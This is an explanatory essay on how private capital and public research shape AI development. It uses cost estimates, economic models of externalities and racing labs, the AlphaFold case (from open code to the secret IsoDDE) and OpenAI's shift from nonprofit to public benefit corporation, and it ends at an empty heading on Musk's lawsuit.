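# Private Funding and Public Research in AI Development, and the Incentives of Profit-Driven Laboratories

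## Who pays for AI development, and how funding can shape it

Companies build most of today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems using private capital, meaning money from investors, lenders or a parent company that expects a financial return. Universities and public bodies work with far smaller sums. Industry and academia did similar amounts of AI research until the early 2000s, according to Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, a summary of a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Compared with a university on a public grant, a company that must repay its backers may build different systems and favour different rules, or it may do much the same work faster and on a larger scale.

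Much of the debate concerns frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind draws on the profits of its owner, Google's parent company Alphabet, while OpenAI and Anthropic have raised most of their money from outside investors.

### Why a leading model needs so much capital

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. A common rule of thumb puts the work at about six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

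operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, at roughly six operations per parameter per token. One high-end chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 9,500 years to perform them. To finish in 100 days, a lab needs roughly 35,000 such chips, which would cost about $1 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which lowers the cost, but this estimate excludes failed runs, smaller experiments, staff, buildings and electricity.

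These sizes are realistic. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes leading models that trained on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days. The most demanding runs drew over 100 million watts. Chips do about ten times as much computing per watt as they did a decade ago, but models have grown faster. Once a successful model is in use, answering queries can take more energy within months than training did.

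A lab commits most of the money for a model before it knows whether the model will sell, so it needs backers who can afford to lose that money. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 and signed a five-year, $300 billion contract for computing capacity that September, according to Stanford HAI. Few public research bodies could raise that much or sign a contract that large.

Capital is not the only thing that determines how well a model performs, though. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, relying largely on careful data selection and cleaning. Stanford HAI calls the two models' results comparable on several benchmarks (standard tests of ability). That description is generous for the one test whose scores Stanford HAI charts, a 2025 mathematics examination. Olmo 3 scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%,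 which is still a small gap given the difference in size.

### The scale of private and public money

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to the research chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. Universities produced one, companies and universities jointly produced five, and other organisations produced two. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that selects models for technical advance, historical significance or citations. It is not exhaustive, and it measures who makes prominent models rather than who does AI research. The counts also differ between versions of the chapter. The chapter itself lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, while its web page (Stanford HAI, *The 2026 AI Index Report*, 2026) lists 59 and 35.

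Investors put $285.9 billion into private AI companies in the United States in 2025, 160% more than the year before, according to Stanford HAI. The large technology companies spend even more on data centres and chips, much of which they rent out to frontier labs. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their October forecasts for capital spending in 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, for a total of $720–740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies. These totals include spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. Adding them to the investment figure would count some money twice, because labs use their investors' money to rent computing power from the companies that own the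 data centres.

The companies say this spending is a response to demand. Hindustan Times' *The new maths* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said even $220 billion would leave the company short of capacity in 2026. Mint's *AI revenues are growing fast, but not fast enough* (2026) reports that by late July the big technology companies had borrowed more than $400 billion that year to pay for the expansion, and that shares in the largest AI firms had fallen 15% since June because shareholders doubted the returns. The borrowers have to earn enough to pay the interest on this debt, whatever their stated missions.

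Public budgets for AI research are much smaller. The US government requested $2.8 billion for AI research across its agencies for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). This is the amount requested, not the amount Congress enacted. Private investment in American AI companies was about a hundred times as large, but the comparison is rough because investors' money also pays for sales staff and for serving customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025) puts the request for all federal research and development, in every field from medicine to weapons, at $181.4 billion. The capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta is about four times that.

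Researchers have mostly gone where the money is, though less so recently. Of the new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who entered industry, academia or government, 77% went to industry in 2022 and 65% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's education chapter. The number joining industry barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number joining universities rose from 79 to 145. Most new PhDs still join companies, but universities took most of the growth. The institute sees this as a challenge to the idea of an academic "brain drain". The figures cover only first jobs, so they leave out professors who move to companies mid-career. They may also reflect where jobs were available as much as what graduates wanted.

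### Public goods, externalities and the race between labs

Economists commonly use externalities to explain why private funders pass over some worthwhile work. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Suppose a research project costs 5 units, returns 3 to whoever funds it, and is worth 12 to society as a whole, the funder included. Society would gain 12 − 5 = 7, but the funder would lose 5 − 3 = 2, and so declines. The decision is neither foolish nor made in bad faith, since the other 9 units of benefit go to people who do not pay. A public body could fund the whole project, or offer a subsidy of a little over 2 and leave the rest to the private funder.

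The same arithmetic can also lead a private funder to go ahead with a project when it should not. If a project costs 5, returns 8 to its funder and does 6 units of harm to others, the funder gains 3 but society as a whole loses 3.

Published knowledge is a public good, which means that many people can use it at once and its producer cannot easily charge them. If a lab publishes a better method for testing whether models are safe, its competitors can adopt it the next day without paying.

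Some evidence suggests that the gap between private and social returns is large in AI. In a study summarised by Stanford HAI, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI tools for a month. They estimated that the tools would bring users $172 billion a year in benefits by early 2026, far more than the companies earn from them in the United States. The economist William Nordhaus found in 2004 that innovators had historically kept only about 3% of the social return from major technologies. Supporters of private funding can fairly cite these figures as evidence that most of the value goes to the public even when profit is the motive. But the survey estimate covers benefits to users and does not subtract harm to anyone else. And if companies keep so little of the value they create, they will first drop projects with high social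 value and low revenue.

Competition adds a problem that no single company can solve. For example, two labs might each have a new model ready and have to choose between releasing it at once and spending six more months on safety tests. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | Lab B tests longer | Lab B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests longer | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
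| Lab A releases at once | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If lab B tests longer, lab A gets 4 by releasing early and 3 by testing longer. If B releases early, A gets 1 by releasing early and 0 by testing longer. A therefore does better to release early in either case, and so does B. Both release early and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both tested longer. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If a regulator fines any lab 2 for releasing early, doing so yields 2 instead of 4, or −1 instead of 1, and testing longer becomes the better choice whatever the other lab does. A company in this position might sincerely support such a rule even though it would never follow it alone.

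Whether real labs are in this position depends on the payoffs. If customers pay more for a well-tested model, so that joint caution is worth 5 to each lab, then caution is the best reply to caution and the labs mainly need to trust each other. Labs that deal with each other repeatedly can also stay cautious, since a lab that abandons caution today can expect its rivals to do the same tomorrow. The problem doesn't require a profit motive, since two governments competing for military advantage could face the same payoffs.

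### Four routes from money to research

Funding can affect which systems AI companies and researchers build, which questions they study, what they publish, and which rules they support or oppose.

A company that needs revenue will tend to build systems for customers who can pay. This has merit, because people must find a product useful before they buy it, but work with few paying customers suffers. Eastwood reports Thompson's example of auditing a company's model for unfairness. One way to do this is to build another model for comparison, which takes resources that outside researchers seldom have.

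Companies can also influence what researchers study without paying them. Ahmed and his co-authors found that industry accounted for 91% of leading benchmarks, and Ahmed worried that young researchers would pursue whatever those benchmarks reward "instead of thinking about things differently". Thompson suggests that AI may be more exposed to this influence than medicine. In drug research, universities can identify new biological targets at reasonable cost and leave the expensive clinical trials to companies. This division is harder in AI because a new function often has to be built on top of an entire large model, which a company owns. Companies also supply academics with free tools. University researchers widely use PyTorch and TensorFlow, machine learning software libraries that Meta and Google, respectively, first developed.

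AI developers are clearly publishing less about their models, though the cause is harder to establish. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 and made it open source for only four; in 2020 the two groups were about equal. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much large AI companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 points to 40 in a year (Lynch, 2026, *Inside the AI Index*). Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities increasingly struggle to examine or reproduce the systems their own research depends on. Commercial secrecy is probably part of the explanation, since disclosure helps competitors. But a lab might also withhold details to prevent misuse, and a public laboratory with an equally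 powerful model could well do the same.

Theory does not predict whether a company will support or oppose a given rule. A company may oppose a limit that cuts its sales. It may support one that also binds its rivals, for the reason shown in the payoff table, or one that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. Telling these motives apart requires looking at what a company does when a specific rule would cost it money.

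### When a difference is not influence

Sponsorship bias is a tendency for research to favour its funder's interests through choices about questions, methods or publication. It can occur without fraud. If a company pays for ten honest evaluations of its product and publishes only the three that turned out well by chance, readers will be misled even though every published result is accurate.

A company's choice of whom to fund can make it look as if its money changed what researchers study, even when it didn't. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 50 work on language models and 50 on fairness. A company funds 40 from the first group and 10 from the second. Now 80% of the funded researchers work on language models, compared with 20% of the unfunded ones, yet nobody has changed topic. This selection effect can also distort comparisons of quality. If companies pick researchers whose papers already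 attract many citations, industry-funded papers will look more influential even if the funding added nothing.

Better evidence on whether funding changes researchers' judgement comes from following the same researchers before and after a grant, or from comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. A lottery among equally good applicants would be better still. Even if funders change no one's judgement and only select researchers whose work already suits them, they still affect the field. Funded researchers can hire assistants and buy computing time, so their topics grow while others do not.

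Public funding also steers research, which further complicates comparisons between public and private work. The Congressional Research Service notes that most federally funded research in the United States serves the missions of the agencies that pay for it. The National Science and Technology Council says federal AI research "intentionally complements industry investments to help achieve U.S. global dominance in AI". Priorities can also change quickly. The White House's 2027 budget proposal combined $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers with a 10% cut to non-defence research, according to *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026).

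Who chooses the projects is also disputed. Thousands of scientists have objected to a proposed change to federal rules that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, decide which research proposals receive grants, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended the change, saying that too few grants now go to unconventional ideas and that National Science Foundation awards would still depend on merit.

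In China, the line between public and private money is unclear. State-initiated "guidance funds" aim both to earn a return and to advance the government's strategic priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and the institute's figures for private investment exclude that money.

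## AlphaFold: a private laboratory building on public data

AlphaFold is a series of AI systems from Google DeepMind that predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker of the University of Washington. The systems learned from five decades of publicly funded data. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have disclosed less about each new system. Both supporters and critics of private research can cite AlphaFold as evidence.

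### Protein folding and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. In a living cell the chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs will bind to it. Biologists can read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, cheaply from an organism's DNA, but finding the shape of a single protein by experiment takes months or years (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). By 2021 experimenters had found the shapes of about 100,000 distinct proteins, out of billions whose sequences were known. Researchers had been trying for more than 50 years to predict the shape from the sequence alone.

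The Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive, holds the solved structures. It opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to *Protein Data Bank*. By 2024 it held more than 227,000. The US government has supported it continuously, currently through the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, according to *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models*. Partner centres in Europe and Asia help run it.

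The archive is a public good of the kind described earlier, and structural biologists might have been tempted to use it without adding to it. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* explains that journals and grant agencies prevented this by requiring them to deposit their structures. The same article puts the archive's budget at about $5 million a year, while *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* cites an estimate that repeating the experiments behind it would cost about $19 billion, or very roughly $100,000 per structure. Anyone may use the data free for any purpose, including a commercial one.

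### The CASP contest and what DeepMind built

Every two years, research groups test their methods in a contest called the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have recently solved but not yet made public, so no team can look up the answers. Teams submit predictions, which assessors compare with the experimental results.

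One common measure of error is the root-mean-square deviation. An assessor lays the predicted structure over the real one, measures the distance d between each pair of matching atoms, and calculates

r.m.s.d. = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 14th contest, CASP14, in 2020, against 146 entries. Jumper and colleagues left out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein so that one loose end could not dominate the result. Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre.

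| CASP14 entry | Median error, backbone | Median error, all atoms |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.96 Å | 1.5 Å |
| Next-best entry | 2.8 Å | 3.5 Å |

A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide, so AlphaFold 2 typically placed the backbone to within one atom's width, and its nearest rival to within two. The 95% confidence intervals for the backbone figures, 0.85–1.16 Å and 2.7–4.0 Å, are far apart. For the hardest proteins, Google DeepMind (2020) reported a median score of 87.0 out of 100 on another measure, GDT, which averages the share of the backbone that lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of its true position. DeepMind's first AlphaFold had won the 2018 contest with about 59.

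These results are unusually trustworthy for a company's product because DeepMind did not choose the proteins or score the predictions. AlphaFold was slightly less accurate on a larger set of 3,144 protein chains added to the PDB after its training data cutoff, with a median backbone error of 1.46 Å.

AlphaFold 2 begins by searching databases for related proteins in other species and lining up their sequences. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change at one often needs a compensating change at the other. The network passes information back and forth between this alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It updates the table by considering amino acids in threes, because the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. A last stage converts the table into atomic positions,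 and the system feeds its output back through the network several times to refine it.

AlphaFold needs a great deal of public data besides the PDB. Jumper and colleagues tested it without two large collections of protein sequences, many of them from soil and sea water. Dropping either collection lowered the average CASP14 score by less than one GDT point, but dropping both lowered it by 6.1. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University, the only one of the paper's 34 authors from outside DeepMind, built one of the collections. He had Korean public grants, and other CASP teams also used his collection.

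DeepMind mainly contributed people and the freedom to experiment. The final training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, which a well-equipped university could have managed. But few universities could have kept some 30 scientists and engineers on one problem while they tried and discarded designs. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* compares the PDB's $5 million a year with DeepMind's total expenses of £595 million, only a fraction of which went to AlphaFold.

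### From open code to a proprietary engine

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021 with its source code and weights (the trained parameters) under an open-source licence, along with a detailed description of every component. With the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), part of an intergovernmental laboratory, it also opened a free database of predictions. The database grew from about 300,000 structures in 2021 to over 214 million, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*, and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* now list more than 241 million. But DeepMind also sought patents, and Jumper and colleagues declared two full and five provisional applications in its name.

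AlphaFold 3 followed in May 2024. Google DeepMind built it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet also owns and Hassabis leads. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) showed that the model could predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. The model clearly beat standard docking software on 428 proteins with small molecules attached, even though that software started with part of the solved structure. All the scientific data again came from public sources.

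This time *Nature* published the paper without code. Readers got pseudocode (a step-by-step outline that a computer cannot run) and a free website for non-commercial use. Ten scientists objected in an open letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues). One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The website allowed ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, so outsiders could not test one of the paper's central claims. The signatories accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected that the paper had the prestige of a scientific publication while disclosing only as much as "an announcement on a company website".

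*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal allows exceptions to its code-sharing policy and weighs matters such as biosecurity (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). The company, however, initially said that a website struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news story quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Biosecurity may have played a part, but the company's statement is better evidence of why it withheld the code.

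The protest had some effect. After about 500 scientists had signed the letter, the developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months. More than 1,000 eventually signed, as GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* reports. In November 2024 Google DeepMind published the code for running the model (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Addendum*). According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* page, the code now has a permissive licence, but the weights it needs to make predictions do not. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form offers the weights only to people at non-commercial organisations, at Google's sole discretion. Every copy carries an identifier that links it to the request. Users may not work on behalf of a company or use the predictions to train a similar model.

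Under these terms, Isomorphic Labs could use AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs throughout 2025 while its competitors could not. In February 2026 it announced a successor, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), and kept the method secret. The company says that IsoDDE doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on protein–drug structures unlike those in its training data, as The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap* reports. Its 27-page technical report gives results but few details of the method, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called IsoDDE a major advance and added that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said the company had no plans to reveal them. The company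 described what it published as a preview of "a subset" of the engine's capabilities.

| System | Method | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Full description | Open | Open |
| AlphaFold 3 (May 2024) | Description and pseudocode | Withheld | Withheld |
| AlphaFold 3 (since November 2024) | Description and pseudocode | Available to run the model | On request, for non-commercial use |
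| IsoDDE (2026) | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

### Attempts to rebuild AlphaFold 3

Academics in the OpenFold project, which AlQuraishi helped to lead, had already trained a copy of AlphaFold 2 from scratch and matched the original's accuracy. AlphaFold 3 was harder to reproduce. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that this was because the published description left out small technical settings. Stephanie Wankowicz, the first author of the protest letter, said in the same article that other teams had come "close, but not super precise".

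The gap is clearest for antibodies, which are the basis of many expensive medicines and whose binding to their targets is difficult to predict. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes*, a 2025 comparison on complexes that the models had not been trained on, found that AlphaFold 3 beat two early imitations, Boltz-1 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Chai-1 from a start-up. But AlphaFold 3 did much worse when a complex was unlike anything in its training data. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* reports that RosettaFold-3, an open model, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

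In October 2025, OpenFold released a preview of OpenFold3, its version of AlphaFold 3. OpenFold said the preview matched AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules. It performed slightly worse on single proteins and much worse on antibodies, according to a summary of its technical paper in Neurosnap's *OpenFold3*. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium published an improved version along with the training data, which Google DeepMind has not released for AlphaFold 3. The consortium called the new version competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most tasks but still listed antibodies as a weakness.

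By July 2026 other open models had passed AlphaFold 3 even on antibodies. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* found that three of them, ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE, beat AlphaFold 3's published results, including on one set of 172 cases. Tamarind Bio hosts such models for customers, so it has an interest in the result, though it says it was sceptical at first. The catching up was not all academic, since Protenix comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

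Withholding the code and weights therefore seems to have delayed competitors by about two years at most. By then Isomorphic had moved on to IsoDDE. Developers of open models are also improving on parts of the original. Boltz-2, which MIT scientists released in 2025, predicts both where a drug binds to a protein and how strongly, although Isomorphic reports that IsoDDE predicts binding strength better.

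Future models may depend more on private data. The head of the software company Apheris told Science News that only about 2% of the structures in the public databases include a drug-like molecule. Pharmaceutical companies have thousands more in their own files. Five of them have agreed to train OpenFold3 together without showing one another their structures. Each trains a copy on its own data, and Apheris combines the trained copies into a shared model. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data explains IsoDDE's performance, because his team is still making large gains with public data. If he is right, university groups can still catch up.

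### What private money added

AlphaFold 2's error in CASP14 was about a third of the next-best team's. Every team could download the same public protein structures, so the difference came from DeepMind's people and methods, which Alphabet paid for. DeepMind then gave away the code, the weights and more than 200 million predictions. Even Wankowicz and colleagues, in their letter of protest, called AlphaFold 2 "a breakthrough moment for structural biology" and listed work that others had built on it in drug discovery, evolution and protein design.

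It is harder to say what would have happened without DeepMind. The second-best team at CASP14 did better than the winner of the previous contest, so the rest of the field was improving too. In 2021, after DeepMind had outlined its approach, Baker's university group published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The contest results fit two explanations. Public laboratories may have been only a few years behind, or finding the method may have needed a company's resources, even if copying it was easy once somebody had shown what worked.

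AlphaFold 2 is also weak evidence about private research in general, because DeepMind was not yet selling drugs or drug research and had little to lose by giving the model away. Comparing it with AlphaFold 3 provides a rough before-and-after test, since the same laboratory, led by many of the same people, published both in the same journal and used the same kind of public data. The main change was that Isomorphic now had a use for the model, and DeepMind disclosed less. Competition had also grown, so commercial interest may not be the only cause, but the company named it as a reason.

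### Pistor's argument about public investment

Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia University, takes a much less favourable view in Social Europe's *Outsourcing our future to for-profit AI*. She wrote it in autumn 2024, before Google DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code. She argues that AlphaFold could not exist without the protein data that taxpayers paid scientists to gather and organise, and quotes Jumper saying that public data were "essential". In her account, companies tend to wait until public research has brought a field close to profit, then secure the gains through patents and trade secrets. Pistor accepts that DeepMind made AlphaFold 2 and its code public, but says that its patents give the company the final say over how others use the technology. She blames governments most of all, for handing over years of research without securing a say in its use.

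Her argument fits the later work at Isomorphic better than it fits AlphaFold 2. Isomorphic has built a secret product on research that began with public data, and has signed deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. The PDB is as open as it was before DeepMind used it, and OpenFold trained its rival model on the same public structures. Isomorphic keeps private only its own methods and whatever data it has made or licensed. The PDB's managers also chose to allow commercial use, and drug companies relied on the archive long before AlphaFold. The $19 billion estimate shows how much DeepMind benefited, but the public did not spend that money for DeepMind, and biologists would have needed the structures anyway. Most of the private returns are still hypothetical. Isomorphic's own drugs had not reached clinical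 trials when it announced IsoDDE, and if any succeed, patients will benefit as well as shareholders.

Pistor and her opponents disagree about whether governments should attach conditions to public data, such as a duty to publish any model trained on it. Suppose a model costs a company 5 units to build and earns 8 if it stays secret. If compulsory publication cut the earnings to 6, the company would still gain 1 and the public would get the model. If it cut them to 4, the company would lose 1, so it would not build the model. DeepMind would probably have built AlphaFold 2 under such a rule, since it published the model without one. Isomorphic might not have built IsoDDE, because its business depends on having better predictions than other drug companies. AlphaFold's history does not show how much Isomorphic would lose by publishing, or whether a publicly funded team would have built a similar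 engine if Isomorphic had not.

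## OpenAI: from nonprofit laboratory to public benefit corporation

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By May 2026 it was a company worth $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), though a nonprofit still formally controlled it. Unlike DeepMind, whose parent company Alphabet paid for AlphaFold, OpenAI had no parent company to fund it, and it changed its legal structure in 2019 and 2025 to bring in investors.

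### A nonprofit short of money

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI has no agreed definition, but usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the founders worried about a single person or for-profit company controlling such a technology. A nonprofit can earn money but cannot pay profits to owners, so OpenAI had no shares to sell and depended on donations.

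Backers announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, but OpenAI later said it had received about $137 million in cash donations, including $38 million from Musk. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted to take a majority stake in it or fold OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The other founders refused, and he left the board in 2018.

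### The capped-profit company of 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. The aim was to "raise investment capital and attract employees with startup-like equity", in a line from the announcement that Vice quotes. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. If an investor put in I, the multiple was m and the stake eventually returned R, then

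investor's share = the smaller of R and m × I

nonprofit's share = whatever is left

OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so a $10 million stake could return at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. The nonprofit would receive only the excess, so it would get $2 billion if the stake earned $3 billion and nothing if it earned $500 million.

TechCrunch reported worries that such a high cap would leave OpenAI no different from other start-ups. The cap would have made no difference in most outcomes, but the founders had in mind an extreme one, in which a company that built AGI would collect a large part of the world's income.

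OpenAI negotiated the multiple separately with each investor and expected later investors to accept lower ones. But *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”* cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap doubles about every four years.

OpenAI explained that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and that those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that licensing this technology would pay for research and that OpenAI would refuse any licence that went against its mission.

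### The board dismisses Altman

The nonprofit's board fired Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote in the decision. Within days, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he was reinstated less than a week after his firing. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed him, lost their seats.

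Money helps to explain why the board lost. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and could afford to hire its whole staff. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. But they may have backed Altman because they trusted him, or because they resented a board that barely explained its decision. The board did not say it was stopping a dangerous product. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt later told a jury that the directors' complaints about Altman did not concern safety. The episode is therefore poor evidence that investors overruled a safety decision. It does suggest that a board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives it little practical power if the staff and the main supplier oppose the dismissal.

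According to Fortune (2025), investors told Altman that they did not want the nonprofit's board to be able to put their money at risk again.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The new company would issue ordinary shares, with no cap on investors' returns. OpenAI argued in *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve To Advance Our Mission* that this would let it raise money "with conventional terms like others in this space".

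The first version of the plan would also have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Charities are supervised by the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. After both objected, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. But it rejected a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asking California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, claiming in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". The new structure took effect on 28 October.

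The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim on profits above the caps for shares. Neither attorney general's document gives the size of its stake, but OpenAI put it at about 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received 27%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

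Whether the foundation gained from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have limited investors and employees to a combined $1 trillion, an invented figure. Comparing that arrangement with the foundation's 26% stake leaves out its right to extra shares and any later share issues that would shrink the stake.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's claim with caps | Foundation's 26% without caps |
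|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | About $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The foundation now has a valuable asset it can spend, and Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reports that it has promised $25 billion for health and AI safety. In return, it gave up most of the gain in the extreme case for which the founders designed the cap. Investors' incentives also changed, because ordinary shareholders can gain when the company takes further risks for profit, while investors who have reached a cap cannot.

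The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware statement set out the foundation's powers:

- Through a special class of shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create most kinds of new voting shares.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that falls within the company's own risk limits.
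- It can use the company's models, research and staff without charge, and has the last word on what it reasonably needs.

When deciding on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The head of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot join the board. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission every year and give California 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or of mission.

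These conditions are stricter than the law on public benefit corporations, which lets each board decide how to weigh interests, as The Fletcher School notes. They also have gaps. Only two of the foundation's directors have to stay off the company's board, so most of the people who supervise the company may also run it. The foundation may give up its special shares. Its right to remove directors is not exclusive, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan. Outside safety and security, the directors can weigh the mission against profit, whereas the earlier company's operating agreement put the mission first. The mission therefore counts for less, as Tech Policy Press warned before the terms were final.

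Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure supports Weissman's point.

### Musk's lawsuit

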